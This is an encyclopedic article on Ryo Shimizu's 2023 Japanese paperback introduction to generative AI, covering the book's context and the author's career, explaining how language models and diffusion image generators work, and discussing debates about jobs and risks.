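# Ryo Shimizu's "Kyōyō to shite no Seisei AI" (2023), a Japanese introduction to generative AI

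## The book, its author and the moment it appeared

*Kyōyō to shite no Seisei AI* (教養としての生成AI, roughly "Generative AI as General Knowledge") is a short Japanese introduction to generative AI by Ryo Shimizu (清水亮), a programmer and entrepreneur. The Tokyo publisher Gentosha published it in 2023 as a paperback in its Gentosha Shinsho series, when millions of people had just begun to use programs such as ChatGPT. Shimizu covers current AI research and its history, how to use the new tools at work, and the abilities people should develop now that these tools exist.

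Generative AI, *seisei AI* in Japanese, is software that produces new text, images or other content after training on large collections of examples. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. People use LLMs to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, is an image generator, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In both, the user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the program returns a result. *Introductory Uses of Generative AI and Points to Note*, a primer from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the example of someone who asks for ideas for a rainy-day trip and is offered hot springs, museums and factory tours.

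### The format and the title

A *shinsho* (literally "new book") is a cheap, small-format Japanese paperback that introduces one subject to general readers. Iwanami started the first such series in 1938. Most large Japanese publishers now have one, and the series run to hundreds of volumes. Munechika Nishida's *Seisei AI no Kakushin* (2023) ("The Core of Generative AI"), a competitor to Shimizu's book, was number 705 in NHK Shuppan's series. Japan's National Diet Library lists it at 235 pages and 18 centimetres. Tomohiro Inoue's *AI Shitsugyō* (2023) ("AI Unemployment"), number 634 in the SB Shinsho series, is the same height and has 263 pages.

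Audible's listing for Shimizu's *Kyōyō to shite no Seisei AI* gives no page count or print price for the paperback, but a comparable book suggests its approximate length and a low price. A slightly later SB Shinsho introduction by Shota Imai had 256 pages and sold for 990 yen (about $7), according to *Thinking about How to Live with Generative AI* (2025), a book notice by the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. Audible also lists a recording of Shimizu's book, narrated by Kōji Ōtani (大谷幸司), at $17.37, with a PDF of supplementary material.

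Ordinary business books from the same months were longer and more expensive. Ryuji Noguchi's *How AI & the Humanities Work Together in the ChatGPT Era* (2023) has 368 pages, includes fifty case studies and lists at 1,760 yen. A shinsho has no room for fifty case studies. The format suits an overview that a commuter can finish in a few train journeys, but it leaves little space for evidence, including evidence for any forecasts.

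*Kyōyō* means general culture, the knowledge that people expect an educated person to have. Japanese universities also use the word for the general-education courses that students take outside their specialism. A publisher who puts *kyōyō to shite no* ("as general culture") in front of a subject is promising readers that they will understand it well enough to discuss and judge it, not that they will get professional training or step-by-step instructions. The phrase also carries some social pressure, since a gap in one's kyōyō is embarrassing. Publishers know that the word sells. Shinsei, for example, publishes Satoshi Kurihara's AI primer *Sakku to Wakaru Business Kyōyō: AI no Kihon* ("Business Kyōyō at a Glance: The Basics of AI").

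The word *kyōyō* in the title reflects Shimizu's own interest in the idea, not just a marketing decision. Shimizu had already written *Kyōyō to shite no Programming Kōza* ("A Programming Course as General Knowledge"), which did well enough for the publisher, Chūō Kōron Shinsha, to issue an enlarged edition. Shimizu was still discussing the idea three years after the generative AI book. DeveloperZine's *Kyōyō Is the Technique of Reducing Tokens* (2026), an article for software engineers based on an interview with Shimizu, takes its headline from Shimizu's definition of the word. (Tokens are the units of text, words or parts of words, that a language model reads and predicts.) In the second part, DeveloperZine's *The Engineer the AI Age Needs* (2026), Shimizu argues that once AI writes the code, an engineer's value moves to psychology, kyōyō and ordinary kindness, such as picking up an empty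 can when nobody is looking.

### Shimizu's career

Shimizu, born in 1976, worked in games before moving into AI. As a student at the University of Electro-Communications, Shimizu helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft game console, according to Nippon.com's profile *Shimizu Ryō* (2017). Shimizu joined Dwango, a Tokyo games and internet company, in 1998, became vice president of Dwango North America, and left in 2003 to found the software company UEI.

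Shimizu ran UEI for fourteen years. In *We Will Build the Age When Every Industry Turns to AI*, an interview with Ryōtarō Washio from about the end of 2020, Shimizu admitted to having managed the company by instinct, with no management experience in a large organisation. UEI had about 130 people by the time Shimizu realised that more than 20 was too many. The company had also built enchantMOON, a tablet computer for handwriting, largely because Shimizu wanted for once to make something without holding back. Several companies liked the tablet and proposed working together, including Sony Computer Science Laboratories, a research arm of Sony. In June 2017 UEI and the Sony laboratories set up a joint venture, Ghelia, with Shimizu as president and chief executive.

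Ghelia sold AI to other businesses, such as the Try Group, a Japanese tutoring company. Tutoring firms had been using tests that took several hours to find out what a pupil did not know, and a teacher then had to interpret the results. Try gave its own test to tens of thousands of pupils, and Ghelia used the data to build a system that finds a pupil's weak topics from about ten minutes of questions. A companion system picks practice problems for the entrance exam of the pupil's chosen university. Washio's interview is an adequate record of what the company did, but it appeared on the website of Globis Capital Partners, which had invested in Ghelia in April 2020, so nobody in it asks how well these systems performed.

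Shimizu and Washio discussed AI that makes decisions, rather than generative AI. Shimizu said that people at AI conferences had been most surprised that a program could win at the board game Go. He considered this far more important than telling dogs from cats in photographs, because winning takes analysis and strategy. In the same way, he said, a machine with enough data could read a company's accounts and make a management decision more accurately than a person. Three years later he was writing about generative AI, and Gentosha was marketing the book as an answer to media alarm about lost jobs.

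By then Shimizu had some experience writing for beginners. Earlier work included the programming course, *Yoku Wakaru Jinkō Chinō* ("Understanding AI"), which was out by 2017, and *Programming Baka Ichidai* (roughly "The Life of a Programming Fool"). Two books on generative AI followed in 2023. Shimizu has also continued to do technical work. Shimizu's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, uses the online name shi3z. One post under that name is about an error in running a language model on a million tokens of input, on a machine with four data-centre chips.

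Gentosha calls Shimizu a *dai-ichininsha* (leading authority) of AI research in its blurb. Shimizu's career does not support that description, at least if "research" means academic research. Shimizu is a programmer who founds companies. The closest Shimizu comes to an academic post is as a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo, in the laboratory of Jun Rekimoto, whose field is human–computer interaction. Neither the Nippon.com profile nor the biography in Washio's interview mentions a doctorate or a research paper. Nippon.com's description, "expert in the fields of artificial intelligence and deep learning", is easier to defend. Japanese publishers use titles like Gentosha's freely anyway. Toyo Keizai advertised Noguchi's book the same year with a recommendation from Yutaka Matsuo, "Japan's leading AI researcher".

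Even so, Shimizu may well explain what a tool is good for better than a theorist would, because he has had to make AI systems work for paying clients. But the phrase in the cover copy gives readers no extra reason to trust what he says about where the research is going or how it will affect employment.

### Japan in 2022 and 2023

On 18 August 2022, Bungeishunju published Ryota Kobayashi and Shigeru Shinomoto's *AI Shinsei* (2022), a 288-page pocket introduction to AI for Japanese readers. Four days later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, and the new book already lacked the subject that people were about to ask about. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that day in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022) that Stable Diffusion resembled OpenAI's image generator DALL-E but was completely open source, and that anyone could try it free on a website.

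Other image generators preceded Stable Diffusion. In his slides *The Breakthrough in Generating Images from Text* (2023), Kiyoharu Aizawa, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, dates DALL-E 2 to April 2022 and Google's Imagen to May. Stable Diffusion was more open because Stability AI published the model itself, so other people could alter it and build on it. Under the heading "Cambrian explosion", Aizawa noted that countless derivatives kept appearing. By the end of October, a Japanese handbook to Stable Diffusion was on sale.

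OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, already 1 December in Japan. It passed a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, according to *Shumi no ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT for Fun"), a guide by the technology journalist Mariko Sakai for adults who felt left behind. Sakai writes that people said generative AI would change the world, but also feared that it would take their jobs or weaken their ability to think. She adds that many could not picture what it had to do with their own lives.

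By the summer of 2023, generative AI had reached offices, schools and the front pages. *Toshokan kara Sekai ga Mieru* (2023) ("Seeing the World from the Library"), a public reading guide from Chiba Prefectural Library dated October, lists a range of what was in print. The business weekly *Diamond* ran a 48-page feature on ChatGPT in June. The education ministry issued provisional guidelines for schools on 4 July. On 26 July the *Asahi* newspaper reported that more than nine in ten of the 100 companies it surveyed were using generative AI or considering it. That figure includes companies that were only considering it, and 100 companies can't represent the whole economy, but it does explain why an office worker might have wanted a short book on the subject that month.

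Publishers responded with a series of books on generative AI. Masakazu Kobayashi's *Seisei AI* (2023), a 359-page account from the publisher Diamond, appeared in July, Nishida's shinsho in September, Noguchi's book in October, Inoue's shinsho on unemployment in November and Imai's book the following January. Librarians classified most of these under artificial intelligence, but put Inoue's under labour. By March 2024, bookshops were full of works educating people about generative AI, Ichiro Sato, a professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, wrote in *How ChatGPT Will Change the World* (2024). He responded by giving the risks as much attention as the benefits.

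Shimizu's book belongs to this run, and Gentosha marketed it that way. The publisher's blurb opens with the shock of ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion in 2022, then says that the age in which all hundred million Japanese use AI seems to have arrived already. It ends by dividing people into those who use AI and those who are used by it, and presents the book as a way to join the first group.

### The other book of 2023

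Shimizu's second book of 2023, *Kensaku kara Seisei e* ("From Search to Generation"), is easy to confuse with this one. It is also about generative AI, and its subtitle concerns where the "paradigm shift" set off by the technology is heading. A different publisher, MdN, released it in September. The National Diet Library lists it at 240 pages and 19 centimetres, a centimetre taller than a shinsho, with no series name. It is a separate book, not a new edition of the Gentosha paperback, so a remark by Shimizu or a reviewer about his 2023 "generative AI book" could refer to either unless it gives the title or publisher.

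## How language models and image generators work, and how the book explains them

According to Gentosha, the book's publisher, people who correctly understand the characteristics of generative AI are certain to become far more efficient by using it. Its description of the book puts research and history before uses at work, which suggests that the book covers more of the technology than such books usually did. In October 2023, a reviewer in the Japanese trade magazine *Bulletin JASA* wrote that books about ChatGPT kept appearing but mostly dealt with business, usage tips and legal problems. The reviewer valued one exception, by a working AI researcher, for explaining language models clearly without formulas, but found another, by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, dense and quite technical.

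Gentosha's description of the book doesn't mention any chapter, analogy or formula, so it doesn't show how far Shimizu goes into the mathematics. The few technical details it includes are mostly right. It dates ChatGPT to 2022, whereas the textbook publisher Nihon Bunkyo Shuppan (2026) gives 2023 in a recent supplement. It calls Stable Diffusion a "service", which is a simplification because the model itself was also public. It also groups ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion under one label, although they work quite differently. An LLM writes one token after another, while Stable Diffusion starts from noise and gradually removes it from the whole picture.

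### From counting words to attention

Predicting the next word is a much older idea than ChatGPT. Yusuke Miyao (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, defined a language model in *Principles and Possibilities of Large Language Models* as a model that gives a probability to a string of words. Strings that look like human writing get a high one. The probability of the whole string is a product, with one factor for each word:

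p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. Miyao's example is the opening of Natsume Sōseki's novel *I Am a Cat*: "I am a cat. My name", followed by a gap. (In the novel, the cat has no name yet.)

The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count. In *How ChatGPT Works and Its Impact on Society*, Sadao Kurohashi (2023) of Kyoto University uses a Japanese sentence about "I" and "an apple" that is missing its final word, the verb. The probability of "ate" is the number of times the full sentence occurs in a collection of text, divided by the number of times its beginning occurs. "Punched" would have a much lower probability.

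Counting how often word sequences occur quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and 10²⁰ five-word sequences, which is too many to count in any collection of text. Older models therefore looked only at the last few words. Miyao also points out that they treated two sequences that differed by a single word as unrelated, even if the two meant nearly the same thing.

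Nihon Bunkyo Shuppan objects to a popular explanation of ChatGPT, in which the model has read many stories that begin "Once upon a time, in a certain place" and simply outputs whatever most often comes next, "an old man". Rui Yoshida's *How Text Generation Works* (2026), a set of University of Tokyo slides, gives nearly the same explanation. It is fine as a first step and correct for a short phrase, but almost no passage of several thousand tokens has ever occurred before, so there are no earlier continuations to count.

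A neural network calculates the probabilities instead of looking them up. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and during training, tokens with similar uses end up with similar lists. The Transformer, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), then combines these lists through a calculation called attention.

For every token, the network computes three more lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each total by the square root of the list's length to keep the totals from growing too large. The result is a score for how relevant that token is to the current one. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the values. At the gap in Sōseki's opening, a good model would put a lot of weight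 on "cat", which is several words back and which a model that saw only the last two words could not use. The network repeats this process in many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer for translation. Unlike earlier networks that had to process tokens in order, it could process all the tokens of a training text at once, which made much larger models practical.

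### Training

The attention weights depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable strengths of its connections, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks which token follows. It then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. The penalty is about 1.39 if p was 0.25 and 0.29 if p was 0.75. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The text supplies the right answers, so people don't have to label the examples one by one, as they did for earlier systems. A 2024 introduction from the publisher Gijutsu-Hyoronsha stresses this point.

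The Japanese government research institute NICT finished a language model with 40 billion parameters in May 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's *Trial Construction of a Large Language Model at NICT* (2023), training took 27 days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips and used 350 gigabytes of text that NICT had filtered from 40 billion Japanese web pages. The same training would have taken more than nine years on a single chip. The model still worked only in short passages of unpolished Japanese, and the Cabinet Office did not consider it comparable with ChatGPT.

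Performance improves as parameters, computation and data grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Expectations and Challenges That Generative Models Pose for AI Development*, by the technology journalist Takuji Imai (2024), includes them in a timeline. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, ResNet passed human accuracy at recognition in 2015, and the Transformer followed in 2017, the scaling laws in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. A history of AI written in 2023 has to explain the shift from AlexNet and ResNet, which only labelled pictures, to ChatGPT, which produces something new. The shift surprised experts too. Imai quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who spent fifty years trying to make AI more like the brain because he assumed the brain worked better. He gave up that assumption in 2023.

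Jun Suzuki (2023) of Tohoku University said in a June lecture, *The Technology Behind ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, design, data and training methods, citing competition and safety. He expected the other large companies to be just as secretive. So anyone explaining the newest models that year, including Shimizu, had to reason from older models that their makers had described in print.

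Next-token training alone produces a program that continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with much of this problem in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). First, people wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the LLM trained on these. People then ranked several of the LLM's own answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the LLM wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the LLM to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

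People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method to tune ChatGPT later that year.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

When an LLM writes, it gives every possible next token a score s and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens could come next. Canberra has a score of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. At T = 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

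The program then draws a token at random with those odds. This randomness helps explain why ChatGPT's behaviour changes from one attempt to the next, as Kurohashi demonstrated with a request for a title. One time in three, this imaginary model also produces a grammatical sentence with the wrong city, even though Canberra had the highest score.

At T = 0.5 the scores effectively double, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the model is wrong only about 13% of the time. But a lower temperature does not make a model more truthful in general. Suppose its training text mentioned Sydney so often that Sydney scores 2 and Canberra 1. Lowering the temperature then raises the share of false "Sydney" answers from 0.67 to 0.87. Temperature controls how consistent the answers are, and the formula contains no information about which answer is correct. Once the model has written "Sydney",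 that token also becomes part of the context, and the most likely continuation is probably more text about Sydney.

JAPET's 2026 school booklet on digital learning gives Japanese pupils a short version of this explanation. A text generator calculates the probabilities of words, so it may write plausible falsehoods, and a person always has to check its output. The Cabinet Office's document on the NICT model calls such errors the flip side of creativity. This is only partly right, because although the random draw produces both variety and mistakes, a model can also give its highest score to a wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and creativity doesn't explain that error.

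People sometimes imagine instead that the program has looked up the wrong entry in a database. It has no such database, as Nihon Bunkyo Shuppan explains, because training text only adjusts the parameters. Shimizu put the same contrast into the title of his other book of 2023, *From Search to Generation*. (A chat program can also run a web search and read the results, but that is an addition to the model.)

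Human feedback reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that models tuned with human feedback made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI later argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model does better by guessing, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right.

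### How image generators work

Diffusion models learn by undoing damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), mixed each training picture with random noise according to this formula:

x_t = √ā · x₀ + √(1 − ā) · ε

Here x₀ is the original picture as a list of pixel values, ε is a list of random numbers of the same length, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. The number ā sets how much of the original picture remains, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. At ā = 0.25, √ā is 0.5 and √(1 − ā) is about 0.87, so each value in the noisy picture is half the original value plus about 0.87 times the noise value. A pixel with the value 0.8 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.4 − 0.87 = −0.47.

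During training, the program generates the noise itself, so it can check the network's prediction. It gives the network the noisy picture and the step number, the network predicts ε, and the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the real noise. Gijutsu-Hyoronsha describes this process as learning from pairs of noisy and clean pictures. This is a fair simplification, because anyone who knows the noise can recover the picture. For the pixel above, (−0.47 + 0.87) / 0.5 gives the original 0.8.

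To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. It can't remove all the noise in one step, because dividing by √ā magnifies any error in the prediction. At ā = 0.25, a mistake of 0.1 in the predicted noise puts the pixel off by about 0.17. At ā = 0.0001, close to pure noise, the same mistake puts it off by 10, far outside the range of pixel values. So the program repeatedly removes a little noise and runs the network again on the result. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

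Diffusion is slow on full-size pictures. Rombach and colleagues, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022), trained one network to compress pictures and restore them, and ran the diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion, which came out of this work, shrinks a 512-by-512-pixel picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. This is a large part of why people could run it on a home computer.

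The prompt steers the picture through attention. A text network turns the prompt into one list of numbers per token. Each part of the unfinished picture supplies a query, and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values, so a patch that might become a hat can draw on the word "hat". Most programs also strengthen the prompt's effect. At each step they predict the noise once with the prompt and once without it, multiply the difference by a number such as 7.5, and add the result to the prediction without the prompt. If the prediction for one value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the program uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A higher multiplier makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

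The program's output can look a lot like existing work, even though it never cuts pieces out of stored pictures and pastes them together. JAPET warns pupils in its booklet that features of the training data may show up strongly, and that a picture may resemble an existing character or work even if the user didn't intend it.

### What a 2023 book could not include

Models now do some of what users in 2023 were advised to do in their prompts. In the slides, Yoshida recalls that users got better answers by including worked examples or adding "Let's think step by step". The phrase worked because it led the model to write out intermediate steps, which every later token could draw on through attention. Developers have since trained models to write out such steps unprompted. Yoshida describes these, roughly, as models that do their own prompt engineering, and gives DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 Thinking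 as examples.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how such training can work. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, many times, and a program marks the attempts. If four out of sixteen are right, training makes the tokens of those four more likely and those of the other twelve less likely. This is reinforcement learning, like the last stage of human-feedback tuning, but it rewards correct answers instead of answers people are predicted to like. An experimental version trained this way, without worked solutions to copy, improved its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and began going back over its own steps.

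Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, but a large part of their training now rewards being right. It is therefore misleading to say that the finished model "only predicts what people would write next", though in 2023 that was a reasonable summary of the first stage of training. In a note on the fairy-tale picture, Yoshida says that reasoning models differ. The slides also cover hybrid models, which can either answer at once or reason first. Claude Opus 4.6 lets the user choose, while ChatGPT 5.4 switches automatically.

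AI agents are the other large addition. Programmers had built experimental ones by 2023, so a book from that year could have mentioned them, but not as tools readers would use at work. Yoshida's April 2026 course overview lists them alongside chat programs as an ordinary application of generative AI.

An agent runs an LLM repeatedly. The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and writes a request for one of them in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and writes its next request, and this repeats until the model outputs that the task is complete. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, in an article for a communications ministry journal, describes a broader shift from AI as a tool to autonomous AI, which has goals and chooses its own actions without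 detailed instructions. The Japanese firm ABEJA is already developing autonomous agents for business operations where errors are unacceptable, according to GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2026), an interview on a Japanese economy ministry website.

Small error rates matter much more for an agent than in a chat. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, completes a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Real agents can do better because they can read an error message and try again.

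## What the book says about work and society, and how readers and other authors answered

In its description of *Kyōyō to shite no Seisei AI*, the publisher Gentosha says that the media are stirring up fear of AI taking people's jobs, but that anyone who understands generative AI properly is certain to become much more efficient, in business and in daily life. It warns that AI will use everyone else. Gentosha calls the present an age in which all hundred million Japanese use AI, which echoes a 2015 slogan of Shinzo Abe's government promising a society where all hundred million would play an active part.

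### The case for learning to use AI

Gentosha doesn't give Shimizu's reasons, but there is a good case for this position. In 2023 anybody with a web browser could use ChatGPT, so an employee didn't have to wait for the company to buy a system or hire specialists. Most office jobs also involve many tasks. Someone who writes reports and settles disputes between colleagues can let an LLM draft the reports and spend more time on the disputes.

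Understanding how an LLM works matters because its mistakes are hard to notice. An employee who knows that its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones will check the names and figures in a draft, while a colleague who doesn't may send a made-up figure to a client. If so, knowing how the technology works is more useful than memorising good prompts, which the next model may make obsolete.

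Still, "certain" is too strong. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. If ChatGPT drafts it in five minutes and checking takes thirty, the employee saves twenty-five minutes. If checking takes an hour because every citation needs to be checked, the employee loses five minutes. A 2026 guide from Gijutsu-Hyoronsha, written by an IT instructor, describes a Japanese municipality's chatbot that used residents' photographs to tell them how to sort their rubbish. The project failed because the answers weren't accurate enough. The instructor thinks the municipality should have used AI only to recognise the object and looked up the rule in an ordinary database.

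It is also unclear who counts as "used by AI". The phrase could describe a courier who follows a route and pace set by a program, or an office worker who pastes in answers without reading them. A book about AI would help the office worker but wouldn't do much for the courier, whose employer chose the program.

In its description of the book, Gentosha promises advice on using AI at work and on the abilities people should train, but names no particular use or ability and gives no dated forecast. It also does not mention copyright, regulation, loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The description is only a few sentences long, so the omissions mostly show what the publisher thought would sell the book. Copyright, at least, was a prominent issue in 2023. The Chiba Prefectural Library guide lists a front-page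 story in the *Yomiuri* newspaper of 18 August, in which the newspaper industry's association and other groups called for measures to protect copyright.

Shimizu named some abilities in the 2026 interview, including kindness. But he was talking about software engineers, after three more years of AI progress, so his advice to office workers in 2023 may have been different.

### Efficiency and job loss

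Even if Shimizu is right about efficiency, people may still be right to fear for their jobs. If ten employees write 100 reports a week and AI raises each person's output from 10 to 12.5, eight of them can do the same work. The firm may then dismiss two, or it may cut its prices, attract more customers, sell 125 reports a week and keep all ten. The outcome depends on demand and on the employer's decisions.

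If a firm with ten employees needs only eight, skill with AI may well decide which two leave. The advice to learn AI can therefore be right for each employee without protecting the group, since the firm will still need only eight if all ten read the book and demand stays the same.

The reassurance is harder to accept because Shimizu had earlier told Washio that a machine could make better management decisions than a person. He may have expected managers to use such a machine rather than lose their jobs to it, but a company that trusted the machine's decisions would presumably need fewer managers.

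Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University, took the opposite line on jobs in *AI Shitsugyō*. The question in its subtitle is how generative AI will take our jobs, not whether it will. The book also offers survival strategies for businesspeople, according to the summary in its National Diet Library record. Yasumasa Yamamoto's *After ChatGPT*, another pocket introduction from 2023, likewise covers both which jobs generative AI will eliminate and how to start using it, according to the blog post *Reading Notes: Yasumasa Yamamoto, After ChatGPT* (2023). Authors with opposite views on unemployment could still give the same advice, which suggests that the advice doesn't depend much on the forecast.

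*The Uncertainty That Technological Progress Brings to Workers* (2025), an article in a Japanese journal of labour research, partly supports Gentosha's complaint about the media. It argues that workers worry most about not knowing where technological change is heading or what it is for, and that the change does not in itself make them anxious. Gentosha tells individuals to educate themselves, but an employee who understands LLMs may still not know whether the company plans to close their department. The article instead recommends leadership that keeps workers' trust.

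In her introduction to *How Will We Work in the Age of AI?*, a special issue of the magazine *Works*, Yuriko Irikura (2024) wrote that the public debate was far from finished. She listed employment, pay gaps, human rights and copyright among the open problems. She also objected to people who dismiss older ideas about work as out of date. Work, she said, can be a joy or a hardship, a source of money or a chance to grow, and people do not change as fast as technology. Someone who enjoys writing reports may not be better off writing them in half the time.

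### Readers' reactions

There is little evidence of how readers received Shimizu's book. Its Audible listing has no sales figure or listener reviews, and the comments on the page are about other titles, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Reader ratings on Bookmeter, Booklog or Amazon Japan cannot measure the opinion of readers at large, because readers decide for themselves whether to post. Suppose 10,000 people read a book, of whom 1,000 love it, 1,000 hate it and 8,000 think it is fine. If 5% of those who love or hate it post reviews, and 0.5% of the rest do, the site receives 50 positive reviews, 50 negative ones and 40 lukewarm ones. More than a third of the reviews are then negative, although only a tenth of the readers disliked the book. Reviews are more useful for finding particular faults, such as an error in a chapter, than for estimating how many readers were satisfied.

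The reception is better documented for Shota Imai's *Seisei AI de Sekai wa Kō Kawaru* ("How Generative AI Will Change the World"), an introduction published by SB Shinsho in January 2024. In slides for a Finance Ministry seminar, Imai (2025) reports 100,000 copies, a large number for a book that explains neural networks, and calls the book the best-selling one at the University of Tokyo. Both claims are the author's own, and copy counts in Japanese publishing often refer to copies printed rather than sold.

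Keita Takahashi of Nagoya University, who reviewed the book for the engineers' institute, praised it for explaining Transformers and diffusion models accurately without difficult mathematics. Takahashi also liked its range, from programming and customer service to art and medicine, and recommended it both to beginners and to people with some knowledge of the subject. Takahashi ends the review by asking how readers would feel if they learned that an AI had written it, a question Imai also discusses.

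In *Reading Notes*, Tadashi Shigeoka (2024) gives a more personal reason for reading the book, to get the perspective of a researcher from Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Shigeoka copied out a passage about the skills people need rather than how AI works. It comes from a dialogue between Imai and Matsuo, under a heading about improving metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and learning to think strategically. The speaker, apparently Imai, says that the winning move in a strategy game is often an extreme one, and that the same is true in life. Imai used to play games competitively and once ranked seventh in the world at some of them, so this advice probably worked for him. It is riskier for an ordinary employee, who can't start over after failing.

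### Sato on the risks

In *How ChatGPT Will Change the World*, a 240-page pocket book, Ichiro Sato calls generative AI an incomplete technology and says that companies using it in their operations must confront its risks. He starts with the mistakes LLMs naturally make, but his most interesting examples involve the people who control the system.

In one of these cases, a user asks for a recipe, and the AI includes a particular manufacturer's seasoning. The company that runs the AI could arrange this with an instruction that the user never sees. The recipe might taste good and contain no false statement, so checking facts would not expose the advertisement.

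Sato describes a political version of the same problem. People who get an easy answer tend to be satisfied and stop looking into the information behind it. An authoritarian government could therefore remove inconvenient information from an AI it supplied, and citizens would have little reason to notice what was missing.

This is a serious problem for the idea that understanding the technology puts people in control of it. Someone may know exactly how attention and training work without knowing what the operator added or left out. The most enthusiastic users are also the most exposed, at least if they have stopped checking the answers against other sources.

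Sato's account of political bias is weaker. He reports that ChatGPT tends to produce liberal-leaning text, and repeats the speculation that OpenAI caused this by removing slanderous passages from the training data, which happened to remove more writing by non-liberals. That is possible, but later training on human preferences could have the same effect if the people ranking the answers leaned liberal. His conclusion that developers can easily bias an AI holds under either explanation.

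Sato takes his advice from Yukichi Fukuzawa, the nineteenth-century founder of Keio University, who wrote that there is much deception in the world of belief and much truth in the world of doubt. But checking everything an AI produces takes time, and a company that does so may lose the efficiency that Gentosha promises, so in practice it has to decide which mistakes it can accept.

### Imai's forecast

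Imai expects much more from the technology than Sato does. In August 2024 he told an education ministry panel that, over the next five years, he expected AI to match people with doctorates at white-collar work and to automate most research in fields where work is done entirely on computers. He also made a forecast about physical labour.

In the seminar slides the following year, Imai declared the first two forecasts largely fulfilled. OpenAI's o1 model had appeared about a month after the panel met. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that proposes a study, runs the experiments and writes the paper, had appeared only six days after the panel. Imai's assessment was generous, since a model that beats people with doctorates on test questions does not yet do their jobs, and one system that writes papers had not automated most computer-based research. But the forecasts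 still had more than four years left, and AI has since made much more progress on both.

Imai concludes from cases like these that AI researchers are almost always right about what will happen but expect it to happen later than it does. When one of them says ten years, he assumes three. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT thought that AI would need at least twenty years to understand the content of pictures, and Imai dates the first partial success to 2015. Imai makes an exception to his rule for robots that move like people.

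The rule is too simple, because Imai chose examples that fit it. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Imai quotes at length, said in 2016 that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

Another of Imai's examples is career advice from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who said in 2020 that he steered his own children towards work that machines were bad at. Tegmark suggested teaching, medicine, law, engineering and art, among other careers. By Imai's count, more than half of the suggested jobs are now among those most affected by generative AI. A list of abilities to train, like the one Gentosha promises, could go out of date in the same way.

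Imai also gives a date for automating longer tasks. He cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles every seven months. In March 2025, models could complete tasks of about an hour. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings, or about 52 months. That gives the middle of 2029, within the range of 2028 to 2031 in Imai's slides. The calculation assumes that the doubling continues at the same speed. At five months per doubling, the date would be the spring of 2028.

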